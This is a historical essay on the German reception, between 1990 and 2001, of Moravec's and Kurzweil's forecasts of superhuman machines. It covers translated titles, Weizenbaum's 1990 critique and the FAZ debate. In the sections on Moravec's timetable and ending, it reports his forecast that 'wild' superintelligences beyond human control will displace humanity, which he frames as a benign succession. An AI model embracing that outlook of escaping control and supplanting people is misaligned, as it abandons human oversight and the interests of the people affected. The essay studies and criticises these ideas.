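# The German reception of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil on machine intelligence, 1990 to 2001

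## The books, their German editions and their forecasts

The technologists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil forecast in popular books, published between 1988 and 1999, that machines would become more intelligent than people within a few decades. German publishers released the main books between 1990 and 1999. In 2000 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), a conservative national daily, covered the forecasts in its arts pages. It also covered a warning by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous technologies.

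Moravec, born in Austria in 1948, earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 for work on a camera-equipped cart that a large computer steered through obstacle courses. He later built robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Kurzweil, also born in 1948, is an American inventor and businessman. The German publisher of one of his later books credits him with pioneering work on text recognition, speech synthesis, speech recognition, flatbed scanners and electronic keyboards, and with founding companies in these fields.

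The feuilleton is the arts and ideas section of a German-language newspaper. The French word first meant a supplement of reviews and gossip below the political news, but in Germany the section came to have no close English counterpart. According to the British magazine Standpoint, every major German paper has several pages of it, which carry the liveliest debates of the day, including arguments about assisted suicide or immigration that an English reader would look for in the opinion columns. The FAZ sold about 409,000 copies in 2001 and counted as a newspaper of record. Even Brödner (2001), a hostile reviewer from a labour research institute in Gelsenkirchen, called its arts pages the flagship of the German feuilleton in *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens*.

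### The German editions

| Original | German edition | German title in English |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children: The Future of Robot and Human Intelligence* (Harvard University Press, 1988) | *Mind Children: Der Wettlauf zwischen menschlicher und künstlicher Intelligenz* (Hoffmann und Campe, 1990) | Mind Children: The race between human and artificial intelligence |
| *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (Oxford University Press, 1999) | *Computer übernehmen die Macht: Vom Siegeszug der künstlichen Intelligenz* (Hoffmann und Campe, 1999, 352 pages) | Computers take power: On the triumphal march of artificial intelligence |
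| *The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence* (Viking, 1999) | *Homo S@piens: Leben im 21. Jahrhundert – Was bleibt vom Menschen?* (Kiepenheuer & Witsch, 1999, 512 pages) | Homo S@piens: Life in the 21st century – what remains of the human being? |

The Hamburg publisher Hoffmann und Campe kept the English main title of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) but changed the subtitle. The original subtitle refers to a shared future for robot and human intelligence, while the German one describes a race between them, which implies that one will lose. The French edition became *Une vie après la vie* ("a life after life"), which emphasizes immortality, while the Portuguese publisher stayed close to the American subtitle. Leaving "Mind Children" in English made Moravec's main metaphor, that intelligent robots are our offspring, less accessible to German readers. The computer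 magazine *c't* did translate the phrase when it printed Moravec's article *Geisteskinder* (1996). The article's subtitle again described a contest, with robots overtaking us within forty years.

The German title of the second Moravec book departs further from the original. "Mere machine to transcendent mind" describes the robot's ascent and leaves people out. The German title replaces robots with computers, drops the transcendence and adds a seizure of power. That fits the book only in part. In his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec does expect that robots could displace us from existence "rather quickly", but he regards them as progeny to whom we should give every advantage before we bow out. Casti (1999), reviewing both authors for *Nature* in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, likewise found nothing apocalyptic in Moravec's takeover and saw the robots as heirs.

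The German publisher dropped "spiritual", the most provocative word in Kurzweil's title, and with it the claim that machines will come to have inner lives. The new subtitle, "what remains of the human being?", implies that something will be lost. The American blurb, which LibraryThing reproduces on its page for *Homo sapiens. Leben im 21. Jahrhundert*, called the same book "optimistic and challenging" and promised a marriage of human sensitivity and artificial intelligence that improves the way we live. The at-sign in *Homo s@piens* was a fashion of the internet boom. Frank Schirrmacher, the FAZ editor responsible for the newspaper's later series, thought the resulting title could pass for a parody, in an essay that Edge's *The Third Culture* carried in English.

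Over nine years, two publishing houses used three German titles that shifted the emphasis from what machines will become to what people stand to lose. Publishers usually choose titles with buyers in mind, so the pattern is some evidence of what these publishers thought would interest Germans, but weaker evidence of what Germans thought.

Kurzweil's earlier and tamer book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), also appeared in German. This large illustrated survey of the field was titled *KI*, the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Hanser probably published it in 1993, but the page that confirms the translation, the bookseller Bookbot's *Raymond Kurzweil*, lists neither publisher nor year. The blurb there describes a history of the subject, an easy introduction to its mathematical and philosophical foundations, and an outlook on the coming decade. German readers could therefore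 have known Kurzweil as a guide to the technology before they encountered him as a prophet in 1999.

Kiepenheuer & Witsch reissued *Homo S@piens* in November 2016 as *Die Intelligenz der Evolution* ("the intelligence of evolution"; Kurzweil, 2016), with a foreword by the science journalist Ranga Yogeshwar. The new title dropped the at-sign and the question about what remains of us. The publisher's advertising introduced Kurzweil as the visionary who has been right so far and called his forecasts for the first two decades of the century astonishingly precise, although the second decade still had four years to run. Kurzweil had already marked his own earlier predictions in the 1999 book, as Lachauer noted in a review for a policy research centre in Munich, *Homo S@piens. Living in the 21st Century* (2005). Lachauer accepted Kurzweil's reckoning that nearly all of them had come true on time.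 Between 1999 and 2016, the publisher's selling point shifted from the unsettling content of the forecasts to Kurzweil's reliability as a forecaster.

The reissue lists Helmut Dierlamm, Elke Heinemann and Thomas Pfeiffer as translators. Its publisher and page count match those of the 1999 edition, so the three most likely translated that edition too. Neither Moravec's publication list at Carnegie Mellon nor Brödner's bibliography lists a translator for the two Moravec books.

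The bibliographic record contains little about who read these editions. No print run or sales figure for them has come to light, but there are a few indirect signs of demand. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) listed Germany among the countries where rights had already been sold by the first days of January 1999, so a German publisher had bought the book before the American public had reacted to it. Hoffmann und Campe bought a second Moravec book after publishing a first, which it would have been less likely to do if it had lost a lot of money on the first. Lachauer reviewed the third edition of *Homo S@piens*, which Econ Ullstein List published in Munich in 2003. A third edition suggests continuing demand, though three small editions can add up to fewer copies than one large one, and by 2003 the newspaper debate had given the book publicity it did not have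 at first.

### Moravec's timetable for robots

*Mind Children* opens with the forecast, which Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988, that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." Moravec started from robots rather than reasoning programs because animals evolved senses and movement long before any of them could do logic. He proposed to give machines perception and motor skill first and let intelligence develop on that basis.

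Computing power sets the pace of this ascent. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day with the simpler invertebrates and expected that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade would make reptile-like machines possible. By the time of *Robot* the timetable ran, in Brödner's account of the German edition, as follows:

1. About 2010 come universal robots at the level of a lizard. They interpret complicated three-dimensional images and understand simple speech.
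2. Further generations follow at intervals of ten years, each more intelligent than the last.
3. About 2040 robots reach the human level. They can simulate the world and at the same time reason about their simulation, and they design new programs. They also understand natural language and, with the help of built-in models of psychology, develop consciousness and show feelings.

The first step had slipped by about nine years since 1991, while the last had hardly moved from 2038, fifty years after 1988. Moravec's own figures may explain this. A thousandfold gain in ten years means a doubling every year. In the preview of *Robot*, he put the gain behind the successes of the decade since *Mind Children* at about a hundredfold, or a doubling every eighteen months. Yet he also wrote there that computer power was "now doubling every year", and he kept the end of the timetable roughly where it had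 been. *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 article, was a little more cautious, with robot brains beginning to rival human intelligence by 2050. In it he conceded that robotics had so far failed to live up to predictions.

Moravec's economic forecast follows from his technical one. Once robots can do any job, they build fully automated factories and reproduce in them, each generation smaller and cleverer than the last. Competition among the robot firms then ends capitalism, within a century according to Dewdney (1999) in *We, robots?*, a Canadian review of *Robot*. People live on the proceeds in what the German edition calls "reichen Müßiggang" (rich idleness). Moravec thought this could suit us because human instincts belong to the tribal village, and modern societies need ever longer schooling to train people out of them. People without work could return to something like their ancient way of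 life.

But idleness is only a stage in this forecast. In his preview, Moravec describes "a comfortable retirement before we fade away". "Tame" superintelligences provide this retirement for as long as people manage to keep them tame. He expects the future to belong to the "wild" ones beyond human control, which leave for space, compete there, and finally turn into patterns of information with no fixed body.

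People can go along only through mind transfer, the copying of a person's mental processes into a machine, which Moravec had already described in *Mind Children*. Seyringer (2014), in *Post-zerebrale Utopien*, a study of such hopes in the 1990s, quotes one version of the procedure from the German edition. Surgeons cut the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain and connect the cut ends to a computer. At first the computer only relays and monitors the signals. It uses them to build a model of the person's mental activity, and after a time it begins to insert messages of its own, which give the person new knowledge and abilities. As the brain ages, the computer takes over each failing function. When the brain dies, the mind is entirely in the computer.

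The procedure is gradual in order to persuade, since the patient does not seem to stop existing at any single moment. Whether the patient survives still depends on the premise that a person is a pattern and not the matter that carries it. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was attacking this premise before an Austrian audience as early as February 1990.

### Kurzweil's law, methods and dates

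Kurzweil reached similar conclusions from a general claim about history he called the law of accelerating returns. In Casti's summary, time speeds up exponentially as order grows exponentially, which means that the interval between notable events gets shorter. Kurzweil applied this to everything from the first moments of the universe onwards. Physics gave rise to chemistry, chemistry to biology, and biology to a species that makes tools, each stage faster than the last. Computing belongs to the newest stage and builds on its own results, so the time it needs for a fixed gain keeps shrinking. Casti gives the example that the first million instructions per second took ninety years to achieve, while adding another million now took a day.

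Casti thought that all the available evidence supported the law. The evidence for computing was good, but the wider law is much harder to test, because somebody has to decide which events count as notable, and recent events are easier to remember and list. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines (Review)*, written for an internet mailing list on the politics of networks, Stalder (2000) picked out Kurzweil's claim that technology is inevitable once life takes hold on a planet, and asked how many planets Kurzweil had sampled. Stalder also found the technical sketches quite convincing. The two judgements are compatible, because the forecast for computers needs only the trend in computers.

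Fast hardware does nothing without programs, and for these Kurzweil relied on three methods:

- Recursive search breaks a problem into smaller copies of itself and works through the tree of possible moves, as a chess program does.
- Neural networks are webs of simple units whose connections change with training. Stalder explains the idea with a player who learns to catch a ball by practice and knows nothing of the physics.
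- Evolutionary algorithms generate many candidate solutions, keep the better ones, vary them and repeat.

Kurzweil expected the combination to produce intelligent solutions in all kinds of settings if it had enough knowledge of the world. He did not explain how to combine the three, a gap that Brödner later stressed. He also described a second route, in which brain scanners would improve until researchers could map every connection in a brain. Engineers could then copy the design into artificial networks or, more ambitiously, copy a particular person.

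The book sets out its forecasts in chapters for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil estimates that a $1,000 computer will match the processing power of a human brain around 2019. He expects that by 2029 machines will reach human-level intelligence, it will be possible to scan a brain and duplicate it in a computer, and a debate will begin about whether machines are conscious. By then, implants will have removed most of the handicaps that go with disability, and the great majority of people will have food, shelter and security. By 2099 people and machines will have merged, with no clear line between them, and life expectancy will have lost its meaning for intelligent beings.

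### The arithmetic behind 2020

The hardware date rests on a short calculation, which Stalder reports. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 100 trillion connections between them. Kurzweil counts each connection as a tiny processor that transmits or blocks an impulse 200 times a second. That gives

100 trillion × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second.

A desktop computer of 2000 reached about 10^9. The brain was therefore ahead by a factor of 20 million. Since 2^24 is about 17 million, the performance of desktop machines would have to double a little over 24 times to match it.

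The time needed for 24 doublings depends on the doubling period in Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Writers of the time disagreed about this period. Brödner gives 24 months, Casti gives 12 (for the halving of a chip's area), and many popular accounts give 18. The table shows the result for each period. The last column applies the same method to the lower figure Moravec used in 1999, 100 trillion instructions a second, with the rough assumption that one instruction equals one calculation.

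| Doubling time | Years needed for Kurzweil's estimate | Date | Date for Moravec's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 | 2024 | 2017 |
| 18 months | 36 | 2036 | 2025 |
| 24 months | 48 | 2048 | 2033 |

None of the three rates gives 2020. To close the gap in twenty years, computers have to double in power every ten months on average, a little faster than the fastest version of the law. Kurzweil had two arguments for this pace. The first is the law of accelerating returns itself. If progress speeds up, the doubling time shrinks, so one that starts at twelve months can average ten. The second answers the objection that chips cannot keep shrinking forever. Once flat circuits reached their limit, Kurzweil expected manufacturers to stack them in three dimensions and later turn to DNA or quantum computing. Stalder pointed out that such approaches were still experimental. The second argument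 gives a reason why growth need not stop when flat chips reach their limit, but little reason why it should be faster after that.

The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the brain estimate, though the brain estimate looks like the least certain number in the calculation. If Kurzweil's brain estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by just over three doublings, or about three years at the twelve-month rate. Changing the doubling time from twelve months to twenty-four would move it by twenty-four years.

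A machine with the brain's processing power does not automatically have the brain's abilities, and both men allowed for this in their dates. Kurzweil expected human-level intelligence about nine years after the hardware. Moravec's hardware target was 200 times lower than Kurzweil's, but he set the human level at 2040 or 2050, years after the hardware would have arrived at even the slowest rate in the table.

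## Lectures and press coverage before 2000

German-speaking audiences heard about *Mind Children* before it appeared in German, and as far as the record shows, they heard about it from critics. *Muß der Mensch abdanken* ("must man abdicate?"), an inaugural lecture that Thies (1989) gave at a Hamburg college on 7 December, began with the book and moved on to the more general question of whether computers can think.

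Thies translated the title freely as *Kopfgeburten* ("births from the head") and compressed the forecast. In his version, there would be computers in forty years that performed ten trillion operations a second, built their own offspring and had 10^30 times our intelligence, because they could make chips from the matter of neutron stars. These figures cannot belong to one machine. A computer of that speed would only equal a person, since Moravec then thought ten trillion operations a second were necessary to emulate a single human brain (by 1999 he had raised the figure tenfold). Thies had apparently combined the forecast for about 2030 with a speculation about a much later time, giving the Hamburg audience a more extreme timetable than Moravec's own.

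Thies gave more room to critics of artificial intelligence than to Moravec, but one argument, taken from the American philosopher John Searle, bears on mind transfer. Researchers who think that the right program would have a mind treat the mind as software and the brain as one of many machines that could run it. Searle saw this as a form of the old dualism of mind and body. It implies that even a computer made of beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind if it ran the right program. Moravec also has to assume that the mind can run on different machines, or nobody could move from a brain into a computer.

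### Weizenbaum in Klagenfurt

Eight weeks later Joseph Weizenbaum gave the fullest known German-language answer to Moravec from before 2000. Weizenbaum, born in Berlin in 1923 to Jewish parents, fled to the United States in 1936 and taught computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1963 to 1988. He became famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and then turned against much of his own field in a book published in German in 1977. He was already well known in the German press, and Der Spiegel (1987) had printed a long conversation between him and the information scientist Klaus Haefner under the headline "It is an explosion of nonsense".

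Weizenbaum (1990) gave the lecture *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* ("artificial intelligence as the final solution of the human question") at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria on 1 February. He used his own translations of passages from the Harvard edition of *Mind Children*. He explained that people often asked him to say something positive about artificial intelligence, so he would describe his colleagues' positive vision, which he found terrible.

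The vision holds that the goal of evolution is to perfect intelligence in the universe, that people are the highest stage so far, and that their task is to build the next one, intelligent robots. Digital copying would add immortality. A Beethoven quartet on a compact disc is one very long number, so a thousandth-generation copy is as good as the first. If engineers could record a person in the same form, a robot whose parts rusted could have itself copied and live on.

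This last step assumes pattern identity, the premise behind mind transfer. Weizenbaum read out Moravec's statement that only the pattern and the process in head and body matter and "the rest is mere jelly."

Moravec concluded that very little would be lost if humanity disappeared, because robots would carry on human culture and could keep the details of individual minds in their memories. Humans would withdraw like aged parents. He added that we could be proud of machines that called themselves our successors. Weizenbaum found this a little odd, since we would no longer be there to be proud.

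Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* was perhaps the first publication of ideas that researchers had discussed among themselves for 25 years, and he did not consider Moravec an eccentric. His colleagues could not understand why the book horrified him. He recalled a seminar some twenty years earlier with Marvin Minsky, a leading figure in artificial intelligence at MIT. The participants asked where their loyalty would lie if human beings conflicted with intelligence in the universe. Weizenbaum said he was the only one who voted for human beings.

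He then said it was unimportant whether any of this could be done, though he doubted that it could. It worried him that people proposed such a programme, that society paid for it, that students took it up with enthusiasm and that hardly anybody protested. He argued that ideas change how people behave long before anyone builds anything. His example was a Christian teaching he associated with Calvin, that God made so many poor people to give the rest an opportunity to serve. Anyone who believes this has a reason to leave poverty alone. He thought the idea that humanity will vanish anyway similarly prepares people to regard a nuclear war as not so bad.

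Weizenbaum had read about 25 reviews of the book and complained that every one asked whether the forecast was feasible and missed this point. *Matter Over Mind* (Penrose, 1990), published in The New York Review of Books issue dated the day of the lecture, fits the complaint fairly well. It concentrated on the premise that all thinking is computation, because a reader who accepts that premise seems compelled to accept the rest, even that we will surrender our superiority to robots. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a review for The New Yorker, fits less well, since it began with the place of human beings in the tree of life and its title names the question of loyalty from Weizenbaum's seminar. "Every one" was therefore probably an exaggeration. The publications Weizenbaum named were all in English, so his complaint is no evidence about German critics.

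### A hand on the shoulder

In the discussion after the lecture, someone asked whether a computer could ever take over the experiences of a human life. Weizenbaum answered that this was impossible in principle, whatever the technology. He asked the audience to think of a hand on somebody's shoulder. Someone who had been arrested by the police, as he had, would hear the phrase differently from someone who remembered a lover's hand. He argued that only someone who has had a shoulder can have such associations, and that an artificial shoulder would not be the same. He added that people know a great deal they cannot put into words, which is why poets write poems, and concluded that no string of bits could represent a human being.

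He made a related point the next day in an interview with Uschi Loigge, an arts editor of the Austrian newspaper *Kleine Zeitung*. He said he had understood *King Lear* one way at 23, another at 40 and another at 67, now that he had four daughters, and that a machine has no such life to draw on. He did not doubt computing power itself, and in the same interview he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion within about ten years, which happened in 1997.

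A defender of pattern identity can reasonably reply that the argument works against a robot built from nothing, which has never had a body or a childhood, but Moravec's mind transfer starts with a person who has had both. If the copy is complete, it includes the memory of the arrest and of the lover, and the pattern that Weizenbaum read out runs "in head and body". The copying also doesn't require anyone to put the unsayable into words. A compact disc, Weizenbaum's own example, holds the quartet without any description of what the music means.

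To show that copying must fail, he would have needed a different argument, for instance that the relevant processes in the brain cannot be digitised, and he asserted this more than he argued for it. He also did not address a difficulty that copying does raise. If a person is like a recording, engineers can make two copies, and two people cannot both be the one original. Moravec's defender may answer that survival does not require being the only continuation, but that is a lot to ask someone to accept just before the operation.

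Weizenbaum's moral objection depends partly on his claim that transferring a person into a machine is impossible. If transfer does not work, everyone who tries it dies, and Moravec is wrong that little is lost. If it works, those who move into machines live on, and Weizenbaum's complaint that his colleagues want humanity to disappear is much weaker, though it still holds for people who cannot or will not move. His objection to ranking intelligence above people does not depend on the technology at all. Weizenbaum later gave the best reason for separating the moral objection from the claim of impossibility when he told the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen that human dignity should not depend on what a machine can or cannot do.

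Moravec rejected the charge that robots would make humans extinct. Elon University's *Superhumanism* records his remark that the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But children are human, which is why nobody calls their parents' death an extinction. Moravec's comparison therefore works only for someone who already accepts that robots would be our children in the sense that matters.

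### The comparison with the Nazis

Weizenbaum adapted the phrase "final solution of the Jewish question", the Nazis' term for the murder of the European Jews. He told the Klagenfurt audience that he was well aware of speaking in a country that had taken part in that murder. He gave two reasons for adapting the phrase. First, his colleagues wanted a better world and asked for the disappearance of humanity as part of it, without even saying "unfortunately". Second, the Nazi programme had also been openly stated and printed.

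Weizenbaum developed the second reason in his interview with Loigge, excerpts of which Kleine Zeitung printed on 9 February 1990. He had elsewhere compared *Mind Children* with Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and she asked about it. He replied that in the 1920s everybody had thought Hitler's ideas too absurd to need an answer, and that the same seemed to be happening again. He did not want to forbid Harvard University Press to publish anything. But it disturbed him that the press had published the book without comment, as just another work of science, and he admitted the contradiction.

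A third reason appears in *Das Menschenbild der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("artificial intelligence's image of man"), a conversation that Pörksen (2000) published in a journal of media and church affairs. The Nazis portrayed Jews as vermin, and this metaphor made mass murder seem legitimate. Weizenbaum thought that calling the brain a "meat machine", as Minsky did, also destroys respect for human beings and makes their possible end seem bearable. He accepted machine metaphors as scientific models but objected to the words "nothing but", which turn a partial description into a complete one.

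Pörksen told Weizenbaum that the analogy did not convince him. Weizenbaum answered that it was not surprising that he of all people, "a German Jew", had thought of it, and that somebody else would probably notice something different. He added that Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror every morning, but said that the two shared the degradation of human beings and the fantasy of a perfect new man.

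This answer explains why Weizenbaum thought of the comparison but does less to justify it. The Nazis killed people, whereas Moravec forecast that humanity would retire comfortably and gradually fade away. The vermin metaphor also singled out a group for hatred, while the machine metaphor applies to everyone, including the person using it. The warning about books that seem too absurd to answer is sound, but most absurd books do no harm, so it cannot show that this one would. Weizenbaum had a stronger case for his more modest claim that picturing people as replaceable information processors can make their loss easier to accept. Pörksen doubted even this, arguing that individuals do not simply submit to a metaphor. Weizenbaum pointed to the cheering crowds of the Nazi period.

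Pörksen (2023) dates the conversation to 1998 in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, which includes an English translation. Some of it may be older, since Pörksen published another interview with Weizenbaum in the magazine Universitas in 1997 under a title meaning "the vulnerability of the individual is great", and Weizenbaum uses the same sentence in the 2000 text. On either date, Weizenbaum's view had hardly changed since Klagenfurt, but he now explained why he avoided the technical debate. He thought that telling these researchers what their machines cannot do was a losing game, because it only sets off new and perhaps equally unwelcome developments.

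### Research to leave undone, and the envy of childbirth

Ten years before Bill Joy's better-known proposal, Weizenbaum called in Klagenfurt for researchers to refrain from some kinds of work. He said nobody should begin work on an atom bomb the size of a fountain pen, or on connecting a newborn child's brain to a computer. He did not accept that such restraint violated the freedom of science. In his view, scientists can investigate only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so they always choose among them according to values that come from society. He said those values had favoured military research in the United States for fifty years.

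A listener objected that research usually starts harmlessly. Weizenbaum replied that nobody can say exactly when day ends in Klagenfurt, yet everyone knows that midnight is night. In the same way, some research is obviously wrong, and he said it would help a great deal if scientists refused to do it. The listener then made a better objection: by the time the work becomes clearly wrong, researchers are so close to the goal that the closeness itself drives them on. Weizenbaum said they should stop then at the latest, and nobody should use the excuse that someone else will do it otherwise. He was describing what researchers ought to do, which did not address the listener's worry about what they will do. His test also runs into difficulty with Moravec's programme, because Weizenbaum's own colleagues considered it clearly acceptable.

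When another listener asked about particle accelerators, Weizenbaum proposed a moratorium on "big science", by which he meant projects costing more than 50 million dollars a year, such as flights to Mars. He said the questions would still be there for our grandchildren, and that population, the environment and politics were more urgent. He opposed cutting off research money altogether. He did not say whether any robotics laboratory spent that much, so it is unclear whether the moratorium would have affected Moravec.

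He argued that men in particular pursued such projects out of envy of childbirth (*Gebärneid*; with Pörksen he called it *Uterusneid*, "uterine envy"). Because men cannot have children, he argued, they set out to make better ones that never die. In support, he said that nearly everyone in the field was a man, that he had never come across a woman who programmed compulsively, and that the researchers themselves spoke of their machines as offspring.

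The first two would also apply to much engineering unrelated to artificial life. The third is more relevant, and Thies too had thought of birth when he translated Moravec's title. But a metaphor of parenthood does not show that envy motivated it. Earlier in the lecture, Weizenbaum had compared the compulsive programmer to a gambler who explains away every counterexample to his theory. Weizenbaum's own theory has the same weakness, because he named nothing that would count against it. Even if he was right about the motive, that would not settle whether Moravec was right.

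The last audience member to speak found the lecture quite interesting but thought very few people were aware of the problem or understood it. The comment is one of the few recorded reactions by an ordinary member of a German-speaking audience.

### Moravec in the German-language press

A month later, the magazine of the Hamburg weekly *Die Zeit* published Moravec's own account, *Der Mensch als Maschine* (1990), "man as machine", across seven pages of its twelfth issue that year. The German *Mind Children* came out in the same year, so the article may well have served to promote it. The headline presented human beings as machines, the same view that Weizenbaum had just attacked.

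Other editors followed, mostly at technical and business magazines:

- A Swiss engineering journal carried Moravec's *Der technische Homunkulus* (1993), "the technical homunculus".
- The quarterly of the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, an economic think tank in Zurich, ran twelve pages of Moravec's *Das Zeitalter der Roboter* (1994), at the invitation of Karin Frick.
- The computer magazine *c't* printed *Geisteskinder* in June 1996, at the invitation of Thomas Schult.
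- The online magazine Telepolis published Moravec's *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1996) in the same month, in English and German, at the invitation of its editor Florian Rötzer.

These titles contain less new material than their number suggests. The Zurich article is probably a translation of Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993), whose abstract repeats, almost word for word, a text he had given to an Austrian festival in 1991. But the *c't* article gave German readers a chapter of *Robot* more than two years before the book came out. The American book also reused the two-page strip that the magazine's cartoonist, Marhenke, had drawn for the translation (Marhenke 1996, *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*).

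These invitations show that several editors thought Moravec worth printing, but there is very little evidence of what readers thought of him. No review of his books from these years, and no interview with him or Kurzweil, has come to light from Der Spiegel, Die Zeit or the FAZ. Carnegie Mellon University's *Book Reviews of Mind Children* lists notices in The Washington Post, The New York Times and The New Yorker. German reviews may exist in archives that nobody has searched for this purpose, so the gap does not prove that the papers ignored him, although the critic Hermes later accused the FAZ of doing so. The arts desk of at least one paper, Kleine Zeitung, did cover him, and Loigge's interview took up part of two pages there ten years before the FAZ series.

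There is even less on Kurzweil. In the essay that Edge carried in 2000, Schirrmacher claimed that hardly anyone in Germany knew Kurzweil's name. He had a reason to exaggerate, because he was presenting Kurzweil to readers as a discovery. But the scholar of religion Krüger (2019) reports in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* ("virtuality and immortality") that he attended a congress of transhumanists, people who hope to overcome the limits of the human body by technology, in London in 2000, and nobody he spoke to there had heard of Kurzweil. The general German public can hardly have known him better than transhumanists did, so his obscurity was not a sign of German backwardness.

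### Festivals, an exhibition and the Sloterdijk quarrel

Artists took an interest earlier than most newspapers. The 1991 programme of Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz, Austria, included *The Universal Robot*, in which Moravec described how future generations of robots would improve. The first generation follows its program rigidly and has "the personality of a washing machine". The second can choose between alternatives at each step, using a number for how desirable each one is. If a robot keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef, it lowers the number for that arm and learns to use the other one. The third generation rehearses the task in a simulation first, so that such collisions happen only there.

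Moravec's ending was milder than the one Weizenbaum had described. In it, industry moves into space, the earth becomes a subsidised nature preserve, and "meek humans" inherit it. Moravec left readers to decide whether humanity would then have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself. Five years later, a German text in the Ars Electronica archive similarly suggested that robots might turn out to be humanity's salvation and that flesh and blood were perhaps not the best basis for intelligent life.

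The American curator Jeffrey Deitch's exhibition *Post Human* came to the Deichtorhallen in Hamburg in 1993. Its artists dealt mainly with remaking the body and the self, for example through cosmetic surgery. The exhibition made the word "posthuman" familiar to a German art public, but it is poor evidence that this public knew Moravec's forecasts.

A much louder argument about the future of human beings broke out in 1999, the year *Homo S@piens* and *Computer übernehmen die Macht* appeared. In July the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk gave a lecture at Schloss Elmau in Bavaria, *Regeln für den Menschenpark* ("rules for the human zoo"). He asked whether humanism had failed to tame people through education and whether societies would need rules for the genetic selection of human beings. In September Die Zeit and Der Spiegel attacked him for using words such as "breeding" and "selection", which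 in Germany recall Nazi racial policy. Sloterdijk accused the philosopher Jürgen Habermas of secretly directing the campaign and declared that critical theory, Habermas's school of thought, was dead.

The quarrel was about genes, not robots, but it showed that the feuilletons would carry a weeks-long debate about the technical alteration of human beings, and that participants would frame it in terms of the Nazi past. Weizenbaum had framed Moravec's forecast the same way in Klagenfurt nine years earlier, without starting a comparable debate.

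## The Frankfurter Allgemeine series of 2000

Frank Schirrmacher, the editor who brought Kurzweil and Joy into the FAZ's arts pages, was a 40-year-old literary scholar when the series began. He had become head of the arts department in 1989 and one of the paper's publishers in 1994. The publishers run the FAZ jointly in place of an editor-in-chief, so he had a good deal of freedom to decide what the arts pages covered.

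Schirrmacher came to the subject through genetics. On 18 April 2000 the paper published his *Die Patente der Fliege* (2000), "the fly's patents", a portrait of the American geneticist Craig Venter, whose company Celera was racing a public consortium to read the human genome. In *Dies ist ein Handelskrieg* ("this is a trade war"), an interview in the same issue, Venter, Schirrmacher and Müller-Jung (2000) discussed the abuse of gene patents. Five weeks later Schirrmacher complained that the public treated Venter's work as only a matter for the patent office, although patents had been in the headline of his own interview.

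### The manifesto of 23 May

Schirrmacher opened the essay announcing the series with this complaint. He wrote the essay, published in English as *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech* (2000), in New York. His main example was Kurzweil, whose obscurity in Germany he blamed partly on the title *Homo S@piens*.

Schirrmacher also tried to explain why European intellectuals were silent. He argued that they took the computer for another appliance, like the car or the refrigerator, because they had met it as a "retraining program", first from typewriter to computer and then from computer to Internet, with a lot of fumbling over cables and plugs. This may well have been true of people he knew, but he named no one and quoted none of their writing. The harshest phrase in the essay, "Europe has stopped thinking", came from Jaron Lanier, the American programmer credited with the term "virtual reality". Schirrmacher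 quoted it twice without disagreeing.

Schirrmacher allowed that Kurzweil might be wrong to expect more change in the next 20 years than in the whole twentieth century, but thought the claim "definitely worth talking about". That is reasonable, since a forecast with such large consequences deserves attention even if it is fairly unlikely to come true. How much attention it deserves depends on how likely it is, and Schirrmacher offered little on that beyond some figures from Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief research strategist.

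Myhrvold had said that computers had become a million times faster since 1970 and would keep up this pace for another 20 years. Schirrmacher correctly explained that a factor of a million is the difference between a year and 30 seconds, but then wrote that a computer of 2010 would need 30 seconds for a task that would take a 1970s machine a million years. That would require a second millionfold gain in ten years, when the first had taken thirty. At Myhrvold's pace, a computer of 2010 would do about a century of the older machine's work in 30 seconds, and computers would not reach a million years' work in that time until 2030. The English version also gives the number of ways to arrange 59 objects as 10^20 instead of about 10^80, though this could be a misprint. These mistakes don't weaken the case for having a debate, but they suggest that nobody had checked the numbers very closely.

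Much of the essay presents technologists as the successors of famous writers. On 19 May, in the lobby of the Waldorf-Astoria, the 30-year-old Ben Goertzel had 15 minutes to tell Myhrvold about the artificial intelligence he was building for the Internet. The two men spoke of it as a baby. Schirrmacher compared the scene to Sartre holding court in a Paris café and to the young Heine calling on Goethe. These comparisons gave feuilleton readers a reason to care about such people, but did not help them judge whether Goertzel's program would work.

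### The third culture and Edge

Schirrmacher promised articles by theoreticians of the "third culture" over the coming months. John Brockman, a New York literary agent, used this name for scientists who address the public directly on questions once left to literary intellectuals. The name alludes to the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow, who had complained in 1959 that literary people and scientists formed two cultures with little to say to each other. Brockman's website Edge published essays by such scientists together with comments from their peers.

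The FAZ and the website Edge began to exchange material. Edge published Schirrmacher's essays in English, and the first joint project was *The Second Coming*, a manifesto by the American computer scientist David Gelernter that appeared simultaneously in English and German. The exchange gave the FAZ quick access to well-known Americans, but it probably also narrowed the choice of contributors, because critics of the field such as Weizenbaum did not belong to Brockman's circle.

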